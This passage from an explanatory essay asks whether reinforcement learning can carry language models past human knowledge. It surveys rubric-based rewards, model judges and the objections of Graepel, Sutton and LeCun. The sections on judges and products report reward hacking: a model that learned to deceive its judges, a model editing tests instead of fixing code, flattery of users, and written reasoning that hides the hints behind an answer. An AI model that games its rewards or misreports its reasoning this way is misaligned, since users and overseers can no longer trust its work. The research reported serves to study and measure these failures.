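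His evidence for the law as a whole is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record is therefore evidence that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but it provides little evidence about other tasks, which few people have measured. Patel's online shop is also a problem for the law, because orders are easy to check but training on them is still hard.

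Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks it can verify. He doesn't claim that RL will master everything, and a skeptic could accept nearly all of this.

### Environments built for training

Laboratories have responded to the shortage of simulators by building more of them. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how much engineering this takes. An environment has to respond quickly, recover from crashes, run many attempts at once, and stop the model from escaping or overloading the machine. On the web, it also has to cope with pages designed to keep bots out. Each round of training takes longer as tasks grow to several hours.

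Chip design shows that RL can work outside games, and that a task with several goals can still have a usable reward if experts agree on the trade-offs. Google trained AlphaChip with RL to help lay out computer chips, using a reward that combined wiring length, congestion and density. These goals conflict, so the engineers ran many experiments to decide how much weight to give each. On the sixth generation of Google's AI chips, AlphaChip reduced wiring length by 6.2%.

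Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) reported that increases in RL computation were producing major gains in capability. Most of the tasks in such training run on a computer, where a copy of a program behaves just like the original. Models can also invent their own tasks, but each new task still needs a way to check the answer.

Physical and social tasks are harder to simulate. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. For the restaurant, the data would have to show how customers respond to menus that nobody has offered. If a language model played the customers, RL would find plans that appeal to the simulated customers, who may not respond as real ones would.

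Even for software, developers rarely simulate everything. According to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, they have to decide which parts of a complex system to simulate fully and which to replace with a simple stand-in. If the stand-in for a bank accepts every payment, the model never learns what to do when a payment fails.

### Rubrics and model judges

When no program can check an answer, a language model can grade it. Developers often give this judging model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of medical answers. Dylan Patel and Kourabi report that OpenAI also trained its Deep Research tool using judges with rubrics, alongside tasks with known answers. Alibaba's Qwen team applied RL to more than 20 domains, scoring answers with fixed rules and with judges,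 only some of which could see a reference answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula for the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark things the answer should avoid. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about earlier heart trouble, and −2 for recommending a drug dose without knowing the patient. An answer that explains when to call an ambulance, does not ask about heart trouble and recommends no dose scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

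Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how reliable such rewards remain during training. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. They then compared the judges' decisions with those of a panel of three leading models not used in training. In a preliminary test, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

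With the strong judge, the panel's scores rose along with the judge's. The model also improved on HealthBench, which it had not trained on, until the end of the medical run. So RL can raise rubric scores on open-ended questions that have no answer key.

### How models exploit their judges

With the weak judge, the model's reward rose sharply while the panel's scores leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the difference every 25 updates. They took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

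| Share of new credit that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong judge, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run, the panel rejected about two-thirds of what the weak judge counted as new progress. The weak judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The model's HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

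The panel consists of language models too, and may have its own biases. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out about a similar comparison that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap between them grow during training.

The rubrics had a further problem that the strong judge did not solve. The three panel models compared medical answers from before and after training under the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

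The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. In the chest pain example, an answer could earn the full reward even if the advice about the ambulance came after ten paragraphs of other text. HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, so a higher HealthBench score doesn't prove that the answers got better.

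These results come from fairly small models, with one run for each setup. The panel had matched human experts about as well as experts match each other, but that comparison covered individual criteria rather than overall preferences. Having people compare the answers would provide stronger evidence.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons before giving a score. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, used those judges to train other models, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, the trained models eventually earned nearly perfect marks from them, while their marks from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. When the small judges reasoned first, the marks from GPT-OSS-120B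 rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then steeply.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the models, a small version of Llama, had learned a systematic way of deceiving judges instead of doing what users asked. It used this strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from a different experiment. On a public creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and not far behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. As in Karpathy's description of Move 37, trial and error had produced a surprising and very effective strategy, but this one worked by deceiving the judge rather than by doing the task well.

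A judge can make many mistakes without causing this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

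$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If both error rates are 40%, $J$ is 0.2. The advantage of a correct answer is then only a fifth of what it would be with accurate rewards, but training still moves in the right direction. In one cited study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. However, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

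The dangerous errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In another study in the survey, researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

This happens easily because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all of them are wrong, but one contains the magic word and gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Without the faulty checker, all eight would have received zero reward and the model would have learned nothing, so on problems it can't yet solve, it can learn only to cheat.

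Checkable tasks can have faulty rewards too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for wrong solutions that would pass the official tests for programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks in the sample. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

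These failures have reached products. Dylan Patel and Kourabi recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic greatly reduced this in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the training. In 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's rewards, and the model briefly flattered people to an absurd degree. In the Interconnects talk *Crafting a good (reasoning) model*, Lambert explained that RL improves a model wherever gains are easiest, and that qualities nobody measures tend to suffer.

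### Transfer from checkable tasks

Models may not need to practice uncheckable tasks if skills learned on checkable ones carry over. Amodei says Anthropic already sees a good deal of this, but the public evidence is thin. Dylan Patel and Kourabi mention that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. That task, however, has a definite answer. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a method for teaching models when to refuse harmful requests carried over well to unfamiliar situations, but the reward in that training already came from a model judge with a rubric. OpenAI's o1 training produced the largest gains in checkable subjects.

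Mathematics is a more encouraging case, because RL there can evidently do without a formal checker. Sanderson recalls that DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, while its 2025 system worked in ordinary language. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs in ordinary language, with a second check on the quality of the judge's feedback, and that this worked. But a proof in ordinary language is still either right or wrong, and a judge can look for the faulty step.

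A judge can't grade writing by looking for a faulty step. Sanderson thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a very good one, but may not be able to tell a very good student essay from something people would choose to read. If so, training against such a judge would improve a model's writing only to the level of a very good student essay.

### How much of the objection remains

Developers can now build most of the simulators they need for tasks that take place inside a computer, though this takes considerable labor. They have made much less progress on slow feedback. A judge can grade a restaurant plan in a second, but only by predicting what will happen, which is the prejudgment that Silver and Sutton warned about. Their grounded rewards would avoid the prediction, but developers would again have to wait three years for the outcome.

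The lack of an agreed standard is now less of an obstacle to improving a model than Karpathy suggested in 2024, if the judge is strong and the developers stop training in time. But it is still a serious obstacle to an AlphaZero-style leap. A rubric written by physicians rewards what physicians already know to ask for, so it would mark down a medical equivalent of Move 37, and only patient outcomes could show that the physicians were wrong.

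Rubrics and judges have therefore extended RL to more tasks, but they have done less to help it go beyond what people already understand. The superhuman AI researcher in Patel's newer forecast might get around this limit by inventing a method that learns from a few attempts, as people do. That method would need far fewer than 390 copies of the restaurant, but it would still take three years to find out whether each one survived.

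## The objection that language models are the wrong foundation

Some skeptics accept AlphaZero as the example to follow but deny that language models can follow it. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, says that language models don't reason, and Richard Sutton says that they learn the wrong thing. Better simulators and rewards wouldn't satisfy either of them, because both object to the language model itself.

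### Graepel's reading of Move 37

Graepel, who left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, argues that AlphaGo would have rejected Move 37 on intuition alone and played it because of its search. The move persuaded Lee Sedol, who had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, that "surely, AlphaGo is creative," as Dean quotes him from a documentary about the match. Many people have since attributed the move to machine intuition, an account that Graepel disputes in *Don't be fooled – LLMs don't reason*, an essay for MIT Technology Review from around the start of October 2026.

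The essay borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. According to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, Graepel assigns AlphaGo's neural networks to System 1 and its search to System 2. Neither would have been enough alone, because a network that imitates humans would almost never play Move 37, and a search without the networks would have too many possible games to examine.

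Graepel regards a language model as a System 1 trained to the extreme. He accepts that chains of thought have brought real gains, especially in mathematics and code. But the model produces each intermediate step by the same next-token prediction as the final answer. In his view, this extends the intuitive process without adding a separate one that could overrule it.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings give him some support, since the program was rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower without search. But intuition can change too, and as AlphaGo Zero trained, its network learned to immediately suggest moves that had once taken a long search to find. RL can likewise make a language model more likely to write things people rarely write, if they lead to correct answers.

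A system can search by repeating one simple operation. AlphaGo's search ran on computer chips that fetch and execute one instruction after another. A language model that tries an approach, finds a contradiction and goes back to try another is also searching, although less reliably. AlphaGo's program stored exact counts and averages for every move it examined, while a language model has to keep track in its own text and can lose track of an option or misjudge one. Graepel may be right that current models search badly, but that doesn't follow from the fact that they predict tokens.

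### Three missing features

Graepel lists three things that chatbots lack and that scientists would expect of reasoning:

- **An inspectable record of beliefs.** A reasoner should keep an explicit account of the hypotheses it is considering, its confidence in each, the evidence and the open questions, and revise that account as information comes in.
- **Knowledge kept separate from reasoning.** In a language model, what it knows and how it uses that knowledge are tangled together in the same weights.
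- **Explanations that match the real process.** A model may reach an answer in one way and report another.

There is good evidence for the last complaint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning argued for the answer but left out the hint that had decided it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

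Graepel cares about this because of medicine, engineering and science. If an AI recommends the wrong treatment, doctors need to find out whether it relied on bad evidence, made a false assumption or drew a bad inference, and they can't learn that from an explanation invented afterwards.

AlphaGo had these features only in part. Its game tree recorded the moves it had considered and how well each had scored, and its search was separate from its networks. But the scores came largely from a value network, whose knowledge was as hard to inspect as a language model's. The tree would have shown how Move 37 scored, but not why it was good. Schut and colleagues needed a research project to extract a few teachable ideas from AlphaZero. So a system can make the kind of leap the forecasts describe without being able to explain itself.

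### Duvenaud's reply

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied to Graepel on X. He pointed out that people have no inspectable record of their beliefs either, that their knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in one brain, and that they often make up explanations afterwards. He asked whether he himself could reason by Graepel's standard.

Graepel replied that Duvenaud could not reason well unaided, but would do much better with pen and paper, and better still if he strictly followed the scientific method. Graepel said that anyone who just follows a stream of consciousness will fall into cognitive biases, so reasoning needs a structure. Duvenaud then asked whether language models could reason, by this definition, if people gave them similar tools, and whether Graepel planned to do that.

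机器之心 also reports a comment from another user, who argued that pen and paper extend a person's working memory without creating an ability to reason. The user conceded to Graepel that written notes let other people inspect what someone was thinking.

Duvenaud's argument is stronger. Once Graepel allows tools, his claim applies only to a language model working alone, but the laboratories' best systems also run code, keep notes, and in mathematics submit their work to a proof checker. Graepel can still reasonably argue that a system must be designed with a strict, separate judge and a permanent record, and that developers won't get these just by making the language model larger. But even if he is right about that, it doesn't mean language models are the wrong foundation.

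One critic told Graepel that language models already do so many things well that his thesis was either laughable or irrelevant. Graepel asked whether the models were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide on a medical treatment. The critic admitted that the models did not yet meet these standards, but blamed current RL methods rather than the architecture.

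### What Metis Reasoning proposes

Graepel more or less answers yes to Duvenaud's last question. His London company, Metis Reasoning, launched on October 20, 2026 with a white paper, *The Age of Reasoning*. He told Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, that "you can think of Metis Reasoning as a generalisation of AlphaGo." The company's design keeps neural networks for interpreting language and images, and adds an explicit store of knowledge that people can read, edit and restrict access to.

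In *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), the store takes the place of AlphaGo's game tree. It lists what the system has established, what it doubts, what it has ruled out and what remains open. Each reasoning step changes the store, for example by drawing a conclusion, splitting a problem into parts or choosing an experiment. A language model can propose these steps, and the system picks the one that most reduces its uncertainty. A separate judgment system accepts a new claim only if the evidence supports it. The white paper draws on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's description of inquiry as a series of questions put to nature.

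Entropy, measured in bits, is a standard way to put a number on uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a patient is always tired, and the system assigns 50% probability to anemia, 25% to thyroid disease and 25% to sleep apnea. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A blood test that settles whether the patient has anemia leaves no uncertainty half the time and 1 bit the other half, so on average it removes 1 bit. A sleep study that settles whether the patient has apnea removes 0.81 bits on average. The system therefore orders the blood test first, and anyone can look up the reason for that choice.

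If the patient has diabetes, however, the tests will rule out anemia and apnea, and the system will become certain of thyroid disease. A careful design would reserve some probability for causes not on the list, but something still has to add diabetes to the list. AlphaGo never had this problem because the rules of Go supply a list of every legal move. Its search could find Move 37, however unlikely the move looked. In open-ended science, the language model has to write the list, so the search never tests an idea that the model's intuition doesn't propose.

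Using language models as judges is another weak point. AlphaGo's evaluations ultimately came from the results of finished games, whereas Graepel suggests that language models can help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. Models trained against such judges have learned to fool them. Rewarding steps for reducing uncertainty makes this worse, because a model can become certain fastest by accepting claims too easily.

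Metis says it has a prototype that can reason about PhD-level scientific problems. Scientists connected to the founders' biotechnology companies have tested it, and Graepel expects a version for outside testers between January and April 2027. Butcher notes that the company has published no independent benchmarks. Graepel still thinks such systems could eventually replace all existing AI. His essay in MIT Technology Review, published a few weeks before the launch, also serves as an argument for his company.

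### Sutton's objection to text prediction

In September 2025, Sutton told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen if it acts. Patel suggested that the next token in the training text is itself a fact about the world that corrects the model. Sutton answered that the model learns from that token only what to say, not how the world would respond.

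Suppose that in some chess position 70% of beginners capture a pawn and lose their queen. A model trained to predict beginners' moves gets its lowest penalty by giving that capture a probability of 0.7, and more training brings its estimate closer to that figure. A program trained to win will learn never to make the capture. Sutton says that predicting text doesn't count as a goal, because the predictions change nothing outside the model. In his view, no action is better than another without a goal, so nothing can show the model that it was wrong to say what people say.

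The objection is convincing for a base model, though it understates how much text reveals about the consequences of actions. Laboratory reports, repair manuals and game records all describe what happened after someone did something. The objection is less convincing for a model after RLVR, because that model has a goal and a verifier corrects it. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton treated it as an exception. He said that working out the consequences of given assumptions is a form of planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He considered the physical world different because an agent has to learn from experience how it behaves.

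Sutton made this distinction before AI systems solved the famous mathematical problems in 2026, so he did not invent it to explain away their proofs. It means that those proofs hardly count against his view, and that he does not dispute the forecast of a leap in mathematics.

### Learning while acting

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, but Sutton thinks an agent should keep learning for as long as it acts. For example, a delivery robot might expect a trip to take 20 minutes when roadworks have raised the true time to 30. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the observed time after each trip, the error falls from 10 minutes to about 3.5 after ten trips. An estimate stored only in frozen weights would stay 10 minutes too low.

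Instead of learning gradually, a language model can write a note that says "roadworks, allow 30 minutes" and be right on the very next trip. Notes are better than gradual learning for a fact that fits in a sentence, but much worse for skills. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by rereading notes about their falls, and an assistant that has worked in an office for a year may have picked up thousands of small habits that it couldn't write down.

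Sutton and Khurram Javed are pursuing this idea at Oak Lab. In 2026 they argued that an agent is always far smaller than its environment, so it can never learn everything in advance. The company's name recalls OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design that Sutton presented in August 2025. An OaK agent would invent its own subtasks, learn to carry them out and to predict the results, and plan with those predictions. Sutton offered it as a vision for future research, and some of its parts depend on learning methods that don't yet work reliably.

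### Whether human knowledge gets in the way

Patel asked Sutton whether a language model might still be the best place to start, even if experience matters most. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but he objected on historical grounds. In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay from 2019, he had argued that methods that use more computation keep beating methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck improving it, and others then overtake them with methods that scale better.

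DeepMind's Go programs provide evidence for both sides. As Sutton would expect, AlphaGo Zero easily beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games. The human data may have weakened Master, though Master's handcrafted features make the cause uncertain. But the data didn't limit Master to a human level, because Master beat professionals. Those wins matter more than its losses to AlphaGo Zero for judging whether language models can surpass people.

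Self-play also guaranteed AlphaGo Zero some wins to learn from, whereas an agent that starts with no knowledge in a chemistry laboratory could go years without a success. Sutton can cite animals, which learn a great deal without reading, but animals are born with abilities that took a long time to evolve.

### Sutton and the era of experience

Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Silver five months before the interview. The paper and the interview make the same main point, that agents must learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. The paper forecasts where the data will come from and doesn't require an agent to begin as a language model, so it doesn't conflict with his objection.

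The paper and Sutton's own views are harder to reconcile on which route to take. The paper praises DeepSeek-R1, and someone who read nothing else would think that RL on language models was a promising start. Sutton's exception for mathematics removes some of the tension, since R1 succeeded mainly in mathematics and code. The remaining difference is probably the usual compromise of a joint paper, and Silver has since moved toward Sutton's view.

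### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, praised Graepel's essay and said that real reasoning must involve search, which language models can't do. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He wants an agent to plan by comparing these models' predictions, much as AlphaZero compared positions. But he doesn't share Sutton's enthusiasm for RL, which he thinks needs far too much experience to be the main way of learning. He wants systems to learn mostly by watching, for instance from video.

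LeCun has also argued since 2023 that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, the chance of staying on course is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that mistakes are irreversible turned out to be wrong. The agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 used an average of 13 million tokens each. By LeCun's formula, an agent using that many tokens would have needed an error rate below 1 in 19 million for an even chance of staying on course. It is much more likely that the agents made many mistakes and caught them.

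### Results, trust and predictions

Graepel's essay mixes a claim about what language models can achieve with a claim about whether people should trust them. The two claims are independent in mathematics, where a proof that passes a proof checker is correct even if the model's account of how it found the proof is false. But when nobody can check a medical diagnosis in time, the reasons offered for it are much of the evidence that it is right, so people can't safely use a model's best ideas if its explanations are unreliable.

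| Objection | What it concerns | What it predicts that the laboratories' view does not |
|---|---|---|
| Graepel: a chain of thought only prolongs intuition | Results | With equal computation and tools, adding a separate judge and record produces much better new science |
| Graepel: explanations don't match the process | Trust | Written reasoning stays unreliable however far developers scale up |
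| Sutton: a text predictor learns what people say | Results outside mathematics | Agents that start without human text overtake language models in the physical world |
| Sutton: language models don't learn while acting | Results over long periods | The longer the job, the further a model with notes falls behind an agent that keeps learning |
| LeCun: language models can't search or plan | Results, mainly in the physical world | Robots that plan with learned world models beat those run by language models |

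By the end of 2026 none of the three had a system that could test these predictions against the laboratories' best models. Sutton's predictions would be more damaging if they came true, because giving a language model better tools would not fix the problem. Graepel's would be much easier for the laboratories to deal with, because OpenAI or Anthropic could add a separate judge and an explicit record to their existing models if those turned out to help.

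Graepel's claim about intuition also depends on whether RL can make a language model likely to produce solutions that pretraining left very unlikely, which researchers can now measure. If it can, the model's own intuition can go beyond that of the people it learned from. If RL only makes the model choose more often among solutions it would already have written, its intuition stays close to theirs, and moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 have to come from something else.

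## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not

Douglas's comparison with Go becomes much more plausible if RL can produce solutions that the base model would practically never write. If RL only increases how often a language model gives answers it already gave occasionally, training can make the model more reliable, but a leap beyond human knowledge looks unlikely. Researchers test which is true by giving the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and checking whether it catches up with the trained model.

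### How pass@k works

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. It fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

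$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When $k$ is large, the average over all the problems in a test is roughly the share that the model can solve at all, which is called its coverage.

RL can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 11% to 45%. But the trained model never solves the second problem, so its average success rate can't exceed 50% however many attempts it gets. The base model's average passes 50% at nine attempts and reaches 93% at a hundred.

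### The crossing that Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in nearly every comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of math problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on the easier sets and 1,024 on the hardest. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images.

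With one attempt per problem, the trained models did clearly better than the base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

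Longer training made the difference larger. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They contrasted RLVR with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving without an obvious ceiling. A language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program, so it needs pretraining to find any rewards, but pretraining also keeps it close to what it already knows. A model's coverage grew when they trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

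The last two rows of the table probably reflect the small training set as much as RL. At 128 problems per update, training goes through the 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 updates. After update 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which looks like memorization.

The base model might also have guessed some of its correct answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and judged that the base model had reasoned validly at least once on most of them. This judgment was a little generous, because one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead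 of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. But guessing can't explain the whole result, because the same crossing appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

### ProRL and its retest

A month later, researchers at NVIDIA reported the opposite. They had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with the current model so that training could keep changing it. They argued that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as the main example.

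In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of ProRL. Four of the eight had also worked on ProRL, so this was not a hostile review. The team gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the subject, and compared the results question by question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388.

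ProRL's advantage over its starting model varied widely by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%.

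Some of these gains and losses must be luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and it is run twice for 8,192 attempts each, almost half the time one run will solve the question and the other won't. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. ProRL's longer training did produce some new solutions, but fewer than it lost.

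Whether RL finds new solutions may also depend on the model it starts from. ProRL began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested RL with and without that kind of training, using grade-school mathematics and a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained for the study. RL applied straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL applied after training on worked solutions raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The final pass@32 was about the same in both cases, so RL alone had found roughly what the model would have learned from worked solutions.

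### Why training narrows a model

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each of a model's methods is the only one that solves some problems, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, one that solves 80% of problems and one that solves only the other 20%. Its pass@1 is 50%. If RL makes it choose the first method 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74%, but pass@10 on the problems that need the second method falls from 99.9% to 65%.

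From this and a further assumption about the hardest problems, Liu concludes that RL can't expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes that training only shifts probability among a fixed list of methods and can't combine two of them into a third. The experiments are meant to test whether that is true.

Some of the narrowing comes from the training recipe. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group has eight attempts, about 92% of groups contain no success to reinforce, while training on other problems keeps changing the model. Zhou held the model close to its original behavior on these rarely solved problems and trained normally on the rest. This improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

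AlphaGo's developers had run into the same narrowing in 2016, which is presumably why their search worked better with the more varied imitation policy than with the self-play policy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by mixing a base model with its trained version. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1, which RL had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. Just forcing answers to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

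The 4% may understate what RL adds, because each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Move 37 was likewise a single choice that affected the rest of a long game.

### Tasks designed to require something new

Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test for new abilities, because a base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and can already solve most such problems given enough attempts. Several teams have therefore built artificial tasks for which they know what the model has and hasn't learned.

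Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used RL to teach it to combine them. If one function reverses a string and another doubles every letter, applying both to "ab" gives "bbaa". RL on combinations of two functions raised accuracy on combinations of three from near zero to 30%, and on combinations of four to 15%. RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and neither did next-token prediction on the same data. Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k makes RL look useless only on tasks where the base model already does well.

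In two later experiments, the model needed more help than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined functions raised accuracy to 40–48%, and RL then raised it to 50–61%. The likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues started RL on chains of two functions, where the model sometimes succeeded, while the later experiments started on longer chains, where it almost never did.

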